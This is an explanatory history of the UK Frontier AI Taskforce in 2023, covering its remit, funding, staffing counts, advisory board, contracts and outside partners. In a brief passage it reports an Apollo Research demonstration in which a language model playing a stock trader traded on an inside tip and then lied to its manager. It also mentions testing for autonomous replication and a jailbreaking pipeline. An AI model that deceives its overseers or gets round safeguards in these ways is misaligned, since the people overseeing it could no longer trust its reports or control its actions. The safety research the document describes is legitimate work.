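# Evaluation partners, progress reports and risk demonstrations of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, June to November 2023

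## What the taskforce was and what it had to deliver by the summit

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government that existed from April to November 2023. By the time it took that name, its main job was to build a team of researchers inside government who could test the most advanced AI models for risks to the public. The unit belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had initial funding of £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it from June. The taskforce was due to present its first research at the first global AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

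Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023, when Hogarth had been chair of the taskforce for only about four months. The taskforce became the institute on the second day of the summit. AISI changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and now has more than 100 technical staff.

### A remit that moved towards safety

The government's first plan for the taskforce focused more on using AI than on testing it. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. (A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge volumes of data, such as text or images, that can do many different tasks.) The taskforce was meant to develop "sovereign" national capability in this technology and promote its broad adoption across the economy. The initial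 £100 million was to go into infrastructure for foundation models and public service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said the taskforce would also prioritise safety and reliability, because business and the public needed to trust these systems before they would adopt them.

By June the order of priorities had changed. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government's press release of 18 June, lists safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. Because he was an investor in the field he would examine, he agreed to steps such as selling his personal holdings in companies that built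 foundation models or safety tools for them.

The taskforce took its new name on 7 September. That month, Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described it as a body created to take forward AI safety research, although this had been only one strand of the April plan. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later accepted before a committee of the UK Parliament that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety after its March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, but he insisted that the change was one of tone more than substance.

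The older aims remained. In a written statement of 19 September, published by the UK Parliament as *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers gave the taskforce three tasks: to develop the UK's safety research capabilities, to strengthen its general AI capability, and to deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. Only the safety research passed to AISI. On 2 November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the other two as policy functions within the department, as set out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers had expected public-service pilots by about late October, but Hogarth reported none in either of the taskforce's two progress reports.

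This history makes the £100 million a poor guide to how much safety research the taskforce could do. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society on 26 October that the government had "already invested £100m in a new taskforce", and called this more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. But in April the government had assigned the money to infrastructure and procurement, and in September ministers still described it as money to help the UK adopt safe AI. The government did not give the share for safety research on any of these occasions. Some of the taskforce's money, probably a good part of the £100 million, was also for a financial year that had not yet begun, since DSIT promised AISI a continuation of the taskforce's funding for 2024 to 2025 as a yearly amount.

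### Its place in government

Hogarth liked to call the taskforce "a start-up inside government". The June press release compared it with the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The new taskforce was to have the same agility and delegated authority, so that its chair could make decisions quickly.

The taskforce's formal arrangements were more ordinary. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as functionally a part of DSIT. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer responsible for the taskforce's use of public money. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, the Treasury applied its usual controls on departmental spending, and new appointees were subject to the usual rules on conflicts of interest. A team of civil servants worked alongside the researchers, under a senior DSIT official. Unusually, the chair was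 an outsider who reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State.

That line to the Prime Minister probably mattered a good deal, since much of what the taskforce needed was outside its control. It needed companies to give it access to their models, and it had no existing research laboratory to take over. Six days before Hogarth's appointment, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would share early versions of new models with the government for research and safety purposes (Hersey, 2023, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*).

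### The vocabulary of testing

Frontier AI was the government's term in 2023 for general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day, so the models it covered changed as stronger ones appeared. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit, applied the term mainly to the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It left out powerful systems with a single use, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But when DSIT founded AISI a few days later, it acknowledged that the term was disputed and included narrow systems in the institute's scope if they had high potential for harm.

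A large language model (LLM) produces text in answer to a prompt, an ability it acquires in two phases. During pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting word by word what comes next. Its predictions are random at first and improve as it learns from its errors. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset, either for a specialised task or to make it behave as the developer wants.

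On its own, such a model only returns text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, by software that researchers call a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model to plan how to reach a goal and then to carry out the plan one step at a time. AutoGPT was the best-known agent in late 2023. Agents at that time failed at most tasks, often because they got stuck in loops or could not correct their own mistakes. This limits what researchers could learn about later systems by testing agents in 2023.

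Safeguards are the measures that a developer builds into a model or service to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a crime. A tester has to assess separately what a model is able to do and what a determined user can get it to do, because a model with dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards is a different problem from one that lacks the knowledge.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. DSIT added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. Three months after the summit, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several of its techniques. The quickest is an automated set of questions, which the institute called "broad but shallow" and which gives a first estimate of a model's ability in a field and shows where to test further. In red-teaming,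 experts in a field probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards.

Uplift is the hardest of these ideas to measure. It means how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other tools such as web search. If a model gives correct instructions for something harmful, but a search engine would have given the same ones in the same time, there is no uplift, however alarming the model's answer looks. Grading a model's answers may give some reason to suspect uplift, but measuring it properly requires testing people as well as models. AISI now likens its uplift studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science students as subjects.

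A demonstration is weaker evidence than an evaluation because it shows that a behaviour is possible without measuring how common it is. In a 2023 evaluation, government researchers compared how well language models from 2021 to 2023 answered 101 microbiology questions. Anyone with the same questions could test whether a later model does better. In a demonstration the same year, Apollo Research, one of the taskforce's partners, had a language model play a stock trader at an invented company and gave it an inside tip. The model often traded on the tip and then lied about it to its manager. Apollo ran the scenario repeatedly and could report how often this happened, but the researchers had written that one scenario to put the model under pressure, so the result doesn't provide an estimate of how often a trading system in real use would do the same.

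AISI later made the same distinction about the summit as a whole. The purpose of the session at Bletchley Park, it wrote, was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field. (AISI used its own name for this work, although the taskforce and its partners had done it before the institute existed.)

### The timetable

The taskforce's public record covers just over six months, and half of the important dates fall in the last eight days.

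| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that three AI companies will give the government early access to models |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September | The taskforce publishes its first progress report and becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
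| 18 October | The government announces new contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | The taskforce publishes its second progress report |
| 1 November | The taskforce and its partners present demonstrations on the first day of the summit |
| 2 November | The government launches AISI, and the taskforce becomes part of it |

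Some of these dates mark announcements that came well after the work had begun. The government announced new contracts on 18 October, the date on a post about the announcement by Carruthers (2023) for Advai, one of the three contractors. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, Faculty's contract had started six weeks earlier, on 5 September, with an end date of 3 November, the day after the summit. Officials were also still using the taskforce's old name a month after it was changed. In a notice for another contractor, the security firm Trail of Bits, published on Contracts Finder (2023) on 6 October, they wrote of the "AI Foundation Model Taskforce" and of the safe use of such models across the economy.

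The taskforce's second progress report, published four days after Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, is the fullest account of what the taskforce had built. It is also the best evidence for the taskforce's condition on the day of the announcement, though it comes from the taskforce's own chair, Hogarth. The report places the summit "in just a week's time", when it was two days away, but a later passage says the Prime Minister had announced the institute the week before (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth's team therefore probably wrote part of the text around 26 October and finished it afterwards. This makes the report's figures a fair approximation for that date, though they may include a recruit or partner who joined in the last few days before publication.

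The taskforce's obligations for the summit were never very exact. Two of the government's five published objectives for the meeting bore directly on its work: reaching a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and choosing areas where countries might collaborate on safety research, including the evaluation of models. In September Hogarth wrote that the taskforce's evaluations would "help set a standard for the world". By 30 October the taskforce was promising a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the summit itself, which he hoped would raise awareness of the risks and of the need for coordinated action. This was more modest than the September aim, but it would be unfair to call it a missed target, because Hogarth had not committed in either progress report to finishing any particular test by 1 November.

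The taskforce's change into AISI on 2 November did not by itself add any capability. Donelan (2023) called it a transition into a more permanent structure in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter sent that day to a House of Lords committee. Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed, and DSIT made the taskforce's research team the initial core of the new body. AISI thus started with what the taskforce had assembled since June. Sunak had spoken at the Royal Society of "world-leading capability" to evaluate AI models within government, but a research team that relies on contractors for its methods and companies for its models can produce impressive results that it could not repeat alone. Assessing AISI's starting capability therefore requires distinguishing what the team could do itself, what it could do only through others, and what it could not yet do.

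## The two progress reports and how they counted expertise

Ian Hogarth wrote both of the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress reports in the first person. The government labelled each one an "independent report", although he chaired the body he was describing. When the taskforce issued the second one in October, he explained that he had followed the practice of good start-ups, which keep their investors informed with regular updates.

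The comparison explains much of the reports' tone. Founders write to investors to show momentum and usually to attract new people. The Frontier AI Taskforce's September report twice asked researchers to apply for jobs and invited outside organisations to offer help. Investors can also ask for the accounts, but readers of these reports had no such right. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, nevertheless treated the reports as a form of public accountability. When MPs questioned him about AISI on 8 November, he cited them as part of his department's commitment to transparency, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

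In the September report, Hogarth announced an advisory board, the first researchers and the first partner organisations. He began the passage on recruitment by citing Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth wrote that this had to change. Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce claimed that it had tripled the capacity of its research team, increased its partners to 11, supported a new supercomputer in Bristol and prepared a research programme to show at the summit.

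Neither report gives the number of researchers or the amount spent, names a model that the team had tested, or contains a test result. Some of these omissions are understandable. The team was 11 weeks old in September, and in October Hogarth was saving the results for the summit two days later. Mian also told MPs that not all tests bearing on national security could be made public. But the number of researchers was not secret. Hogarth gave it to a House of Lords committee five days after the first report, as soon as its members asked, and he probably left it out of the reports because he had a more impressive number.

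### Years of experience

That number was the sum of each research team member's years of experience in frontier AI. By Hogarth's count, DSIT had 3 years when he arrived in June. The taskforce had more than 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by 30 October, and AISI had 168 by January 2024.

Hogarth gave the measure more importance as the total grew. "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", he wrote in September, the taskforce had increased it by an order of magnitude. The total had risen from 3 years to 50, about seventeenfold. In October he wrote that the first report had included a promise to hold the taskforce accountable by tracking this total, but the September text contains no such promise. In *AI Safety Institute*, the third report in the series, published in February 2024, Hogarth (2024) called the measure the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). Three months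 later, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he counted more than 30 technical researchers but gave no total of years.

Counting this way is defensible, because experienced people were what the government lacked most, and a simple headcount would give a new graduate the same weight as the head of an Oxford research group. Hogarth had found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. The team he had four months later was a large improvement, however it was measured.

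The total has serious weaknesses as a guide to what the team could do, though. One senior appointment can raise it as much as several engineers. Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI announced as a research director in February 2024, had spent eight years in machine learning, so he counted for nearly as much as three people with the same experience as the team's only researcher in June. A professor with a 20-year career would add as much to the total as five engineers with four years each. The professor might have better ideas about what to test, but the five engineers would almost certainly build more tests.

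The total also grows as existing staff gain experience. Twenty people who stay in their jobs for three months add five years to it, which could account for more than a quarter of the rise from 150 to 168. If the January figure already included Irving, he and the passage of time would together explain most of the rise.

The measure also excludes expertise outside AI. A microbiologist or a computer security specialist would add little or nothing to a count of frontier AI experience, yet the taskforce intended to test whether models could help with biological and cyber attacks. Baroness Harding of Winscombe raised a similar objection at a hearing on 12 September, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good guardrails.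 Hogarth answered that he was connecting them with the government's existing national security experts. This was a fair answer about the taskforce's plans, but the measure he had chosen for reporting progress did not count those experts' knowledge.

### How many people the total represented

Hogarth told the same hearing that the taskforce had 10 people "with real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professor. A later written answer by DSIT said the department "currently" had 14 researchers in the taskforce. The answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, is undated but probably from about 20 October, judging by the question's number. The third progress report gives a figure of 23 technical researchers for February 2024.

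| Time | Years of experience | Researchers | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | more than 50 | 10 | about 5 |
| Late October 2023 | 150 | 14 | nearly 11 |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 | about 7 |

Between September and October the total years of experience tripled, while the number of researchers rose by only 40%. If the ten researchers from September still had about 50 years between them, the four newcomers would have needed about 100, or 25 each. This is hard to believe, since Jade Leung, one of the two recruits Hogarth named in October, had written her doctoral thesis only in 2019.

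More likely, the two counts covered different groups of people. Several researchers may have started in the days between DSIT's answer and the October report. DSIT may also have counted only its own staff, while Hogarth included academics and others who worked with the taskforce part-time. If average experience in October was the same as in early 2024, about seven years, then 150 years would mean 20 or 21 people. The research team therefore probably had between 14 and about 20 members when Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, or 1.4 to about 2 times its September size. Hogarth's claim to have "tripled the capacity" of the team holds only if capacity means combined years of experience.

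Even this range is rough. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, and the two co-founders of one partner organisation were to join on secondment. Someone who works for the taskforce two days a week still adds all their years of experience to the total. Hogarth also did not define frontier AI experience. The transformer, the design on which large language models are based, dates from 2017, so nobody in 2023 could have had much more than six years' experience with it. An average of seven years, let alone eleven, must therefore include earlier work in machine learning or neighbouring fields.

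The published sources also differ on whether the 23 researchers were the whole team or only the new hires. In the third progress report, Hogarth wrote that AISI had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024, which reads most naturally as the size of the whole team. The summary of that report on the AI Security Institute's website describes them as 23 "new" researchers since October. If so, the team would have grown from 14 or more to at least 37, unless many people had left. But the team's total years of experience rose by only 18 over the same period, which would give the newcomers an average of less than a year each. A few departures wouldn't explain so low an average, since Irving alone had eight years. The count of just over 30 in May 2024 also fits much better with a total of 23 in February. The website's summaries are imprecise about partnerships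 too, listing four and six for the two 2023 reports, a total of 10, where Hogarth claimed 11.

### Who joined and who left

The 3 years at the start of the count were those of Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. Donelan had recruited him, and Hogarth later described him as her AI policy adviser. He helped with the taskforce's first hiring in July. So the June figure counted one capable ministerial adviser, and the government probably had almost no capacity to test models at that point.

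Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, worked on deep learning and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). His narrower role was to help the taskforce scope its research programme before the summit. Hogarth did not name the other early researchers, but wrote that they had experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, at the safety organisations Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and at the Center for Human Compatible AI.

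The two people whom Hogarth presented in October strengthened the taskforce in policy and in the study of social harm. Leung had led work at OpenAI on governing artificial general intelligence, including safety protocols for the company's coming models. Rumman Chowdhury ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, had led a team on ethics and accountability in machine learning at Twitter, and had helped to run a very large public red-teaming event at the DEFCON hacker conference that summer. Both had experience that a new testing body needed, but neither was an obvious choice to write the software for running tests, and the taskforce was still advertising for people who could. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described one of its two vacancies, for a senior research engineer who knew how to fine-tune, scaffold and evaluate current models. The other was for a senior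 software engineer to build tools where no suitable product existed.

Krueger and Chowdhury had both left by February 2024, a kind of turnover that a running total of years of experience does not show. Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy after six months helping to set up the organisation, which matches the temporary role Hogarth had given him in September. The reason for Chowdhury's departure is less clear. She left about three months after her appointment, and Hogarth wrote only that AISI had agreed with her to "find other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects. He also recalled announcing her in October as a research director, a title that does not appear in the October report. He mentioned both departures in a passage about strengthening the team after the summit, and in the same report he introduced Chris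 Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, as the new head of research on societal impacts.

The researchers depended on a team of civil servants. Hogarth did not give its size, but he called building it as important as building the technical team. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. The taskforce needed an administrator like Ilott because its researchers could not start until someone had arranged their contracts, security and equipment inside a government department. Permanent Secretary Sarah Munby later said that DSIT's dedicated AI teams had about 120 people, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, but most of them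 cannot have been the institute's technical researchers.

### The advisory board

The board had seven initial members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups and one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit.

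Hogarth thought this was the first time that people like Bengio and the head of GCHQ had sat on the same advisory board. The board gave the taskforce connections that few AI companies or university groups could match. It also had ties to organisations the taskforce paid or worked with, since Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which then housed the taskforce's partner ARC Evals.

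At the Lords hearing, Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She compared it with the inquiry into human fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. Hogarth asked for patience and promised further members. He suggested that Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT, and he defended the emphasis on national security as a question of "sequencing". He argued that the possible harms there were large and that a new team that tried to do everything would achieve nothing. The argument has some force for an organisation with ten researchers and seven weeks to prepare for a summit. But it doesn't explain why an advisory board had to be so narrow, since another member would have taken up very little of the researchers' time.

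Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the government's earlier AI Council, raised a different problem at the same session. He supported the taskforce but said that a separate central group, though able to take in deep technical knowledge quickly, struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. By that reasoning, the taskforce's growth would add only so much to "state capacity", because 50 or 150 years of experience in one unit would not make the rest of government better at judging AI.

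Ministers later cited the advisory board as evidence of the institute's strength. In December an MP asked Donelan when AISI would be fully operational and have a management team. She named Hogarth and then the board, giving as examples Bengio and Keast-Butler, neither of whom was there to run the institute or test models.

### Pay, interests and money

Hogarth called persuading researchers to join the government the hardest problem the taskforce had faced. He told the Lords that candidates were getting private offers ten times as high, and that the leading companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote in October. Mian was more positive in hindsight, telling MPs that DSIT had been pleasantly surprised by the calibre of its recruits. Both accounts can be true, because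 a small team needs only a few people who will accept a large pay cut. Hogarth took no salary and did the job alongside his work as an investor.

Munby (2023) told the Lords committee in a letter of 19 October that she had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail for conflicts of interest, and that they had signed a joint statement on how to deal with each holding. She declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. In December she added that Hogarth would sell his relevant holdings at their value on the day of his appointment, so he could not profit from anything he learned as chair. DSIT had also set up a team to check the interests of other taskforce members. When the MP Rebecca Long Bailey objected that Parliament would have to take her word for this, Munby replied that the process in government usually worked that way.

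The public record contains even less detail on spending. Hogarth told the Lords in September that the Taskforce had so far spent its money mainly on bringing researchers into government. Harding replied that AI researchers were expensive, but £100 million would buy quite a lot of them. Hogarth did not give a breakdown. In November Mian confirmed to MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years.

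Little of it can have gone on salaries. Even if each of the 14 researchers in October had cost DSIT £500,000 a year, the annual bill would have been only £7 million, and most of them had been in their jobs for four months at most. The £500,000 figure is surely far too high, since by Hogarth's ratio the rival offers would then have been £5 million. Civil servants, contractors and computing would have added to the bill, but Hogarth gave no figures for them. In the September report he left the reporting of the taskforce's spending to DSIT's ordinary annual accounts.

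## The eleven outside partners and what each was asked to do

Public records give some detail on six taskforce contracts, worth £1.32 million in total, which DSIT awarded to four companies between July and September 2023. The companies were the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the AI companies Faculty and Advai, and the life sciences consultancy Gryphon Scientific. All four were among the eleven partner organisations that Hogarth counted on 30 October. Most of the other seven were non-profits, and much less is known about the terms on which they worked.

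The word "partner" covered several kinds of relationship. Trail of Bits and Faculty each did government work worth nearly £500,000 or more. The two founders of another partner worked inside the taskforce for a time. Hogarth had at first promised only that his team would be "engaging" with two other partners.

### Why the taskforce bought in expertise

The Taskforce used outside partners mainly because of the summit's date, since researchers were hard to recruit and contractors could start sooner. Trail of Bits began work on 24 July, five weeks after the government named Hogarth as chair, and completed its first contract three weeks before he told the House of Lords that he had ten researchers.

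The partners also had knowledge that a team of mostly machine learning researchers lacked. Testing whether a language model helps a hacker requires knowing which steps of an attack are hard and which are routine, and tests involving dangerous microbes require the same kind of knowledge.

ARC Evals, a non-profit, offered experience in testing AI systems that DSIT lacked. The Frontier AI Taskforce noted in September that ARC Evals had already examined systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It had looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI agent's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and get round obstacles without human help.

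One drawback of using contractors is that their staff take their knowledge with them when the contract ends, unless the client keeps the test questions and software and has people who can run them. DSIT did not state in its published notices who would own these materials. Hogarth wrote in his October report that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences, but he did not say how many came from each, which makes it hard to judge the team's strength separately from that of its partners.

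### How the count reached eleven

In September Hogarth announced an "initial set of partnerships" with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. In the passage on ARC Evals, he said the taskforce would also engage with Redwood Research and a RAND team led by Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton.

The government announced the contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty on 18 October, in a notice that survives as North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). By then officials were naming RAND, ARC Evals and Trail of Bits as organisations the taskforce was working with. When the taskforce added Apollo Research and OpenMined on 30 October, Hogarth listed Redwood and RAND among the partnerships he had already announced.

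| Partner | Type of body | Announced in 2023 | Assignment | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit evaluator | 7 September | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | Research on AI agents |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | 7 September | Develop tests of models' abilities in cyber-attacks | Research on cyber-attacks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | 7 September | Help to develop tests of models' effects on society | Research on societal harm |
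| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | 7 September | Connect the taskforce with the wider scientific community | None known |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research group | 7 September, as "engaging with" | Help with the same agenda as ARC Evals | Research on loss of control |
| RAND | Non-profit research organisation | 7 September, as "engaging with" | Help with the same agenda as ARC Evals | Research on misuse |
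| Advai | AI testing company | 18 October | Explore the weaknesses of LLMs and what they mean for security | None known |
| Gryphon Scientific | Life-science consultancy | 18 October | Identify the potential of LLMs to speed up the life sciences | Research on misuse in biology |
| Faculty | AI company | 18 October | "AI Safety Research Services", not further described | Research on misuse |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | 30 October | Study the possible loss of human control over AI | Stock-trader demonstration |
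| OpenMined | Non-profit software developer | 30 October | Build infrastructure for safety research across organisations | None known |

The total of eleven therefore depends on Redwood and RAND. The taskforce may have made firmer agreements with them in the seven weeks between the reports, but Hogarth did not say so, and without them the total would be nine. The AI Security Institute's website lists four partners and then six more, which fits neither total. Four is right for September if the looser ties don't count. But the October announcements named only five new partners, and adding both Redwood and RAND would make seven. Whoever wrote the website's summary may have added one and forgotten the other, or may have miscounted.

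### What the contracts bought

| Contractor | Contract dates in 2023 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July to 21 August | £164,700 |
| Trail of Bits | 4 to 18 September | £88,000 |
| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September to 20 November | £52,776 |
| Advai | 25 September to 20 November | £122,870 |

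Half of the money went to Trail of Bits. The firm's task throughout was to develop "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities", in the words of its first contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought this work in short stages. According to Contracts Finder, the second contract lasted two weeks, and the third began on the day the second ended. The notice for the third contract, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), has "Phase 1B, Month 2-3" in its title. The weekly price rose with each stage, from about £41,000 in the summer to almost £68,000 in the six weeks before the summit. Trail of Bits probably put more people on the work as the summit approached.

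Biology received far less money. Based on the dates and value listed on Contracts Finder (2023), Gryphon's contract was worth about £6,000 a week, which would probably pay for little more than one full-time specialist. Faculty's was worth about £58,000 a week. RAND also worked on biological risk, so the gap between the two contracts may exaggerate how little attention biology got. Even so, the taskforce had named biology and cyber-attacks as its two main examples of danger.

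Gryphon's and Advai's contracts ran until 20 November, almost three weeks after the summit. The government had promised in October that findings from the three new contracts would go into the summit's presentations and round-table discussions. Anything Gryphon or Advai contributed to the summit was presumably interim work. Faculty's contract ended on 3 November, and DSIT linked the contract's entry on Contracts Finder to the government's introduction to the summit.

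None of the six contracts appears to have gone to open competition. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Faculty, Advai and Gryphon by direct award, which means that officials agreed terms with a single supplier for each contract. For Faculty, they cited a rule in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 that allows this when "competition is absent for technical reasons". DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) states that only Faculty could supply the services and records one tender. The recorded award criterion was price, although there was no other price to compare.

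The paperwork for Trail of Bits is less consistent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) labelled all three of the firm's contracts as orders under a framework agreement, which sets terms with a supplier in advance so that departments can buy quickly. On Contracts Finder, that label covers both a small competition among approved suppliers and a direct purchase from one of them. For the third contract, officials chose "Direct award (under framework terms)" in DSIT's *Framework Award Form*. In a separate notice, they relied on the same technical exception as for Faculty, but also stated that the purchase fell outside the regulations that contain the exception. These inconsistencies look like the result of haste, and nothing in the notices suggests anything worse.

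DSIT was also slow to publish contract notices. It published the notice for Trail of Bits' first contract on the day the contract ended, and the notice for the second more than two weeks after that contract ended. Faculty's contract began two days before Hogarth's September progress report, which did not mention the company. Anyone who relied on the report would have underestimated how much of the research had already been assigned to outside partners.

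Much about these contracts is still not public. DSIT described Faculty's research only by referring to "a unique capability Faculty have", and used almost the same words for Advai in the entry on Contracts Finder (2023). Officials blacked out the prices and the names of the people responsible in the award form for Trail of Bits, although the notices give the total price. Hogarth did not say in either report whether the taskforce paid the other seven partners, or on what terms.

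The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways to govern technology, was instead to second its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the taskforce. They would work there temporarily while still belonging to their own organisation. This probably did more for the taskforce's in-house ability than a contract of the same length would have, because they could work beside the permanent researchers and pass on their methods, though they could also leave when the secondment ended.

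AISI hired the same contractors again after the taskforce became part of it. It gave Faculty a three-month contract worth £1,054,475 from January 2024, again by direct award (Contracts Finder, 2024). This time officials described the research, which covered multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), a "jailbreaking pipeline" for getting past models' safeguards, the obscuring of biological data, and spear-phishing, which is fraud using messages written for a particular victim. Gryphon's new contract began four days after Faculty's and was worth £392,486.78 after an extension in March (Contracts Finder, 2024), more than seven times its 2023 fee. Officials also gave Trail of Bits a further contract without competition, and repeated on Find a Tender, the government's register of larger contracts, that nobody else could supply the services.

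By the middle of March 2024, AISI had committed about £1.45 million to Faculty and Gryphon alone, more than the taskforce had spent on all four contractors. Part of the increase must come from a larger research programme. But the contracts also suggest that, months after Sunak announced the institute, its own staff could not yet do this work. AISI probably would not have paid Gryphon so much more if officials had thought its first work was poor.

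### Three partners without a published demonstration

Advai, the Center for AI Safety and OpenMined do not appear in any of the published demonstrations. Their assignments had little in common, and only Advai was clearly asked to do testing.

Advai is a British company, founded in 2020, that grew out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. It sells tools for stress-testing AI systems. A tester feeds a system unusual or deliberately hostile inputs and records where its performance breaks down, so that the customer knows under what conditions it is reliable. *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023) described the task as identifying and exploring the limitations and vulnerabilities of LLMs and the resulting security implications. In its October notice, the government had named two subjects for the three new contracts: how AI could improve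 human abilities in specialised fields, and the risks around current safeguards. Gryphon's assignment fits the first, and Advai's was probably about safeguards.

The company had also tested computer vision systems, and it is not obvious how well such methods carry over to language models. An image classifier that labels a lorry as a bird has made a clear error that software can count. A language model's answer to a hostile prompt may be partly helpful, or dangerous only in the hands of someone with the right training, so a person often has to judge it. Advai may have solved this problem, but Carruthers gave no results. The government also had good reason to keep any results private, because a detailed account of how to defeat a public product's safeguards would help people who wanted to misuse it. The lack of a published demonstration is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Advai's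 work, though it does prevent outsiders from judging it.

The Center for AI Safety does research and provides research infrastructure and technical advice, but its role for the taskforce was more like that of a go-between. Hogarth wrote that his team would work with Dan Hendrycks and others at the Center before the summit to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community". This could have meant finding reviewers for the taskforce's plans, passing on problems for academics to work on, or helping with recruitment. Hogarth named no product or deadline, and in October he mentioned the Center only in a list of existing partners.

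The assignment still had a sensible purpose, because most people who understood these models worked at companies or universities, and a unit with about a dozen researchers could not follow the whole field. But it is hard to see how anyone could have checked whether the Center had done what the taskforce wanted. The Center is included in the number of partners, but it contributed very little that can be counted towards the government's ability to test a model.

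OpenMined builds open-source software that helps organisations manage access to data, computing power and AI models. The taskforce wanted it to develop and deploy technical infrastructure for safety research "across governments and AI research organisations". Hogarth did not describe the design, but there is a clear need for such infrastructure. A company may refuse to give an outside tester a valuable model. A government may also be unwilling to give the company its test questions, because a good set of questions about biological weapons is sensitive and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to do well on them. Software could remove part of the obstacle by letting the tester run the questions and see the answers while each side kept its material private.

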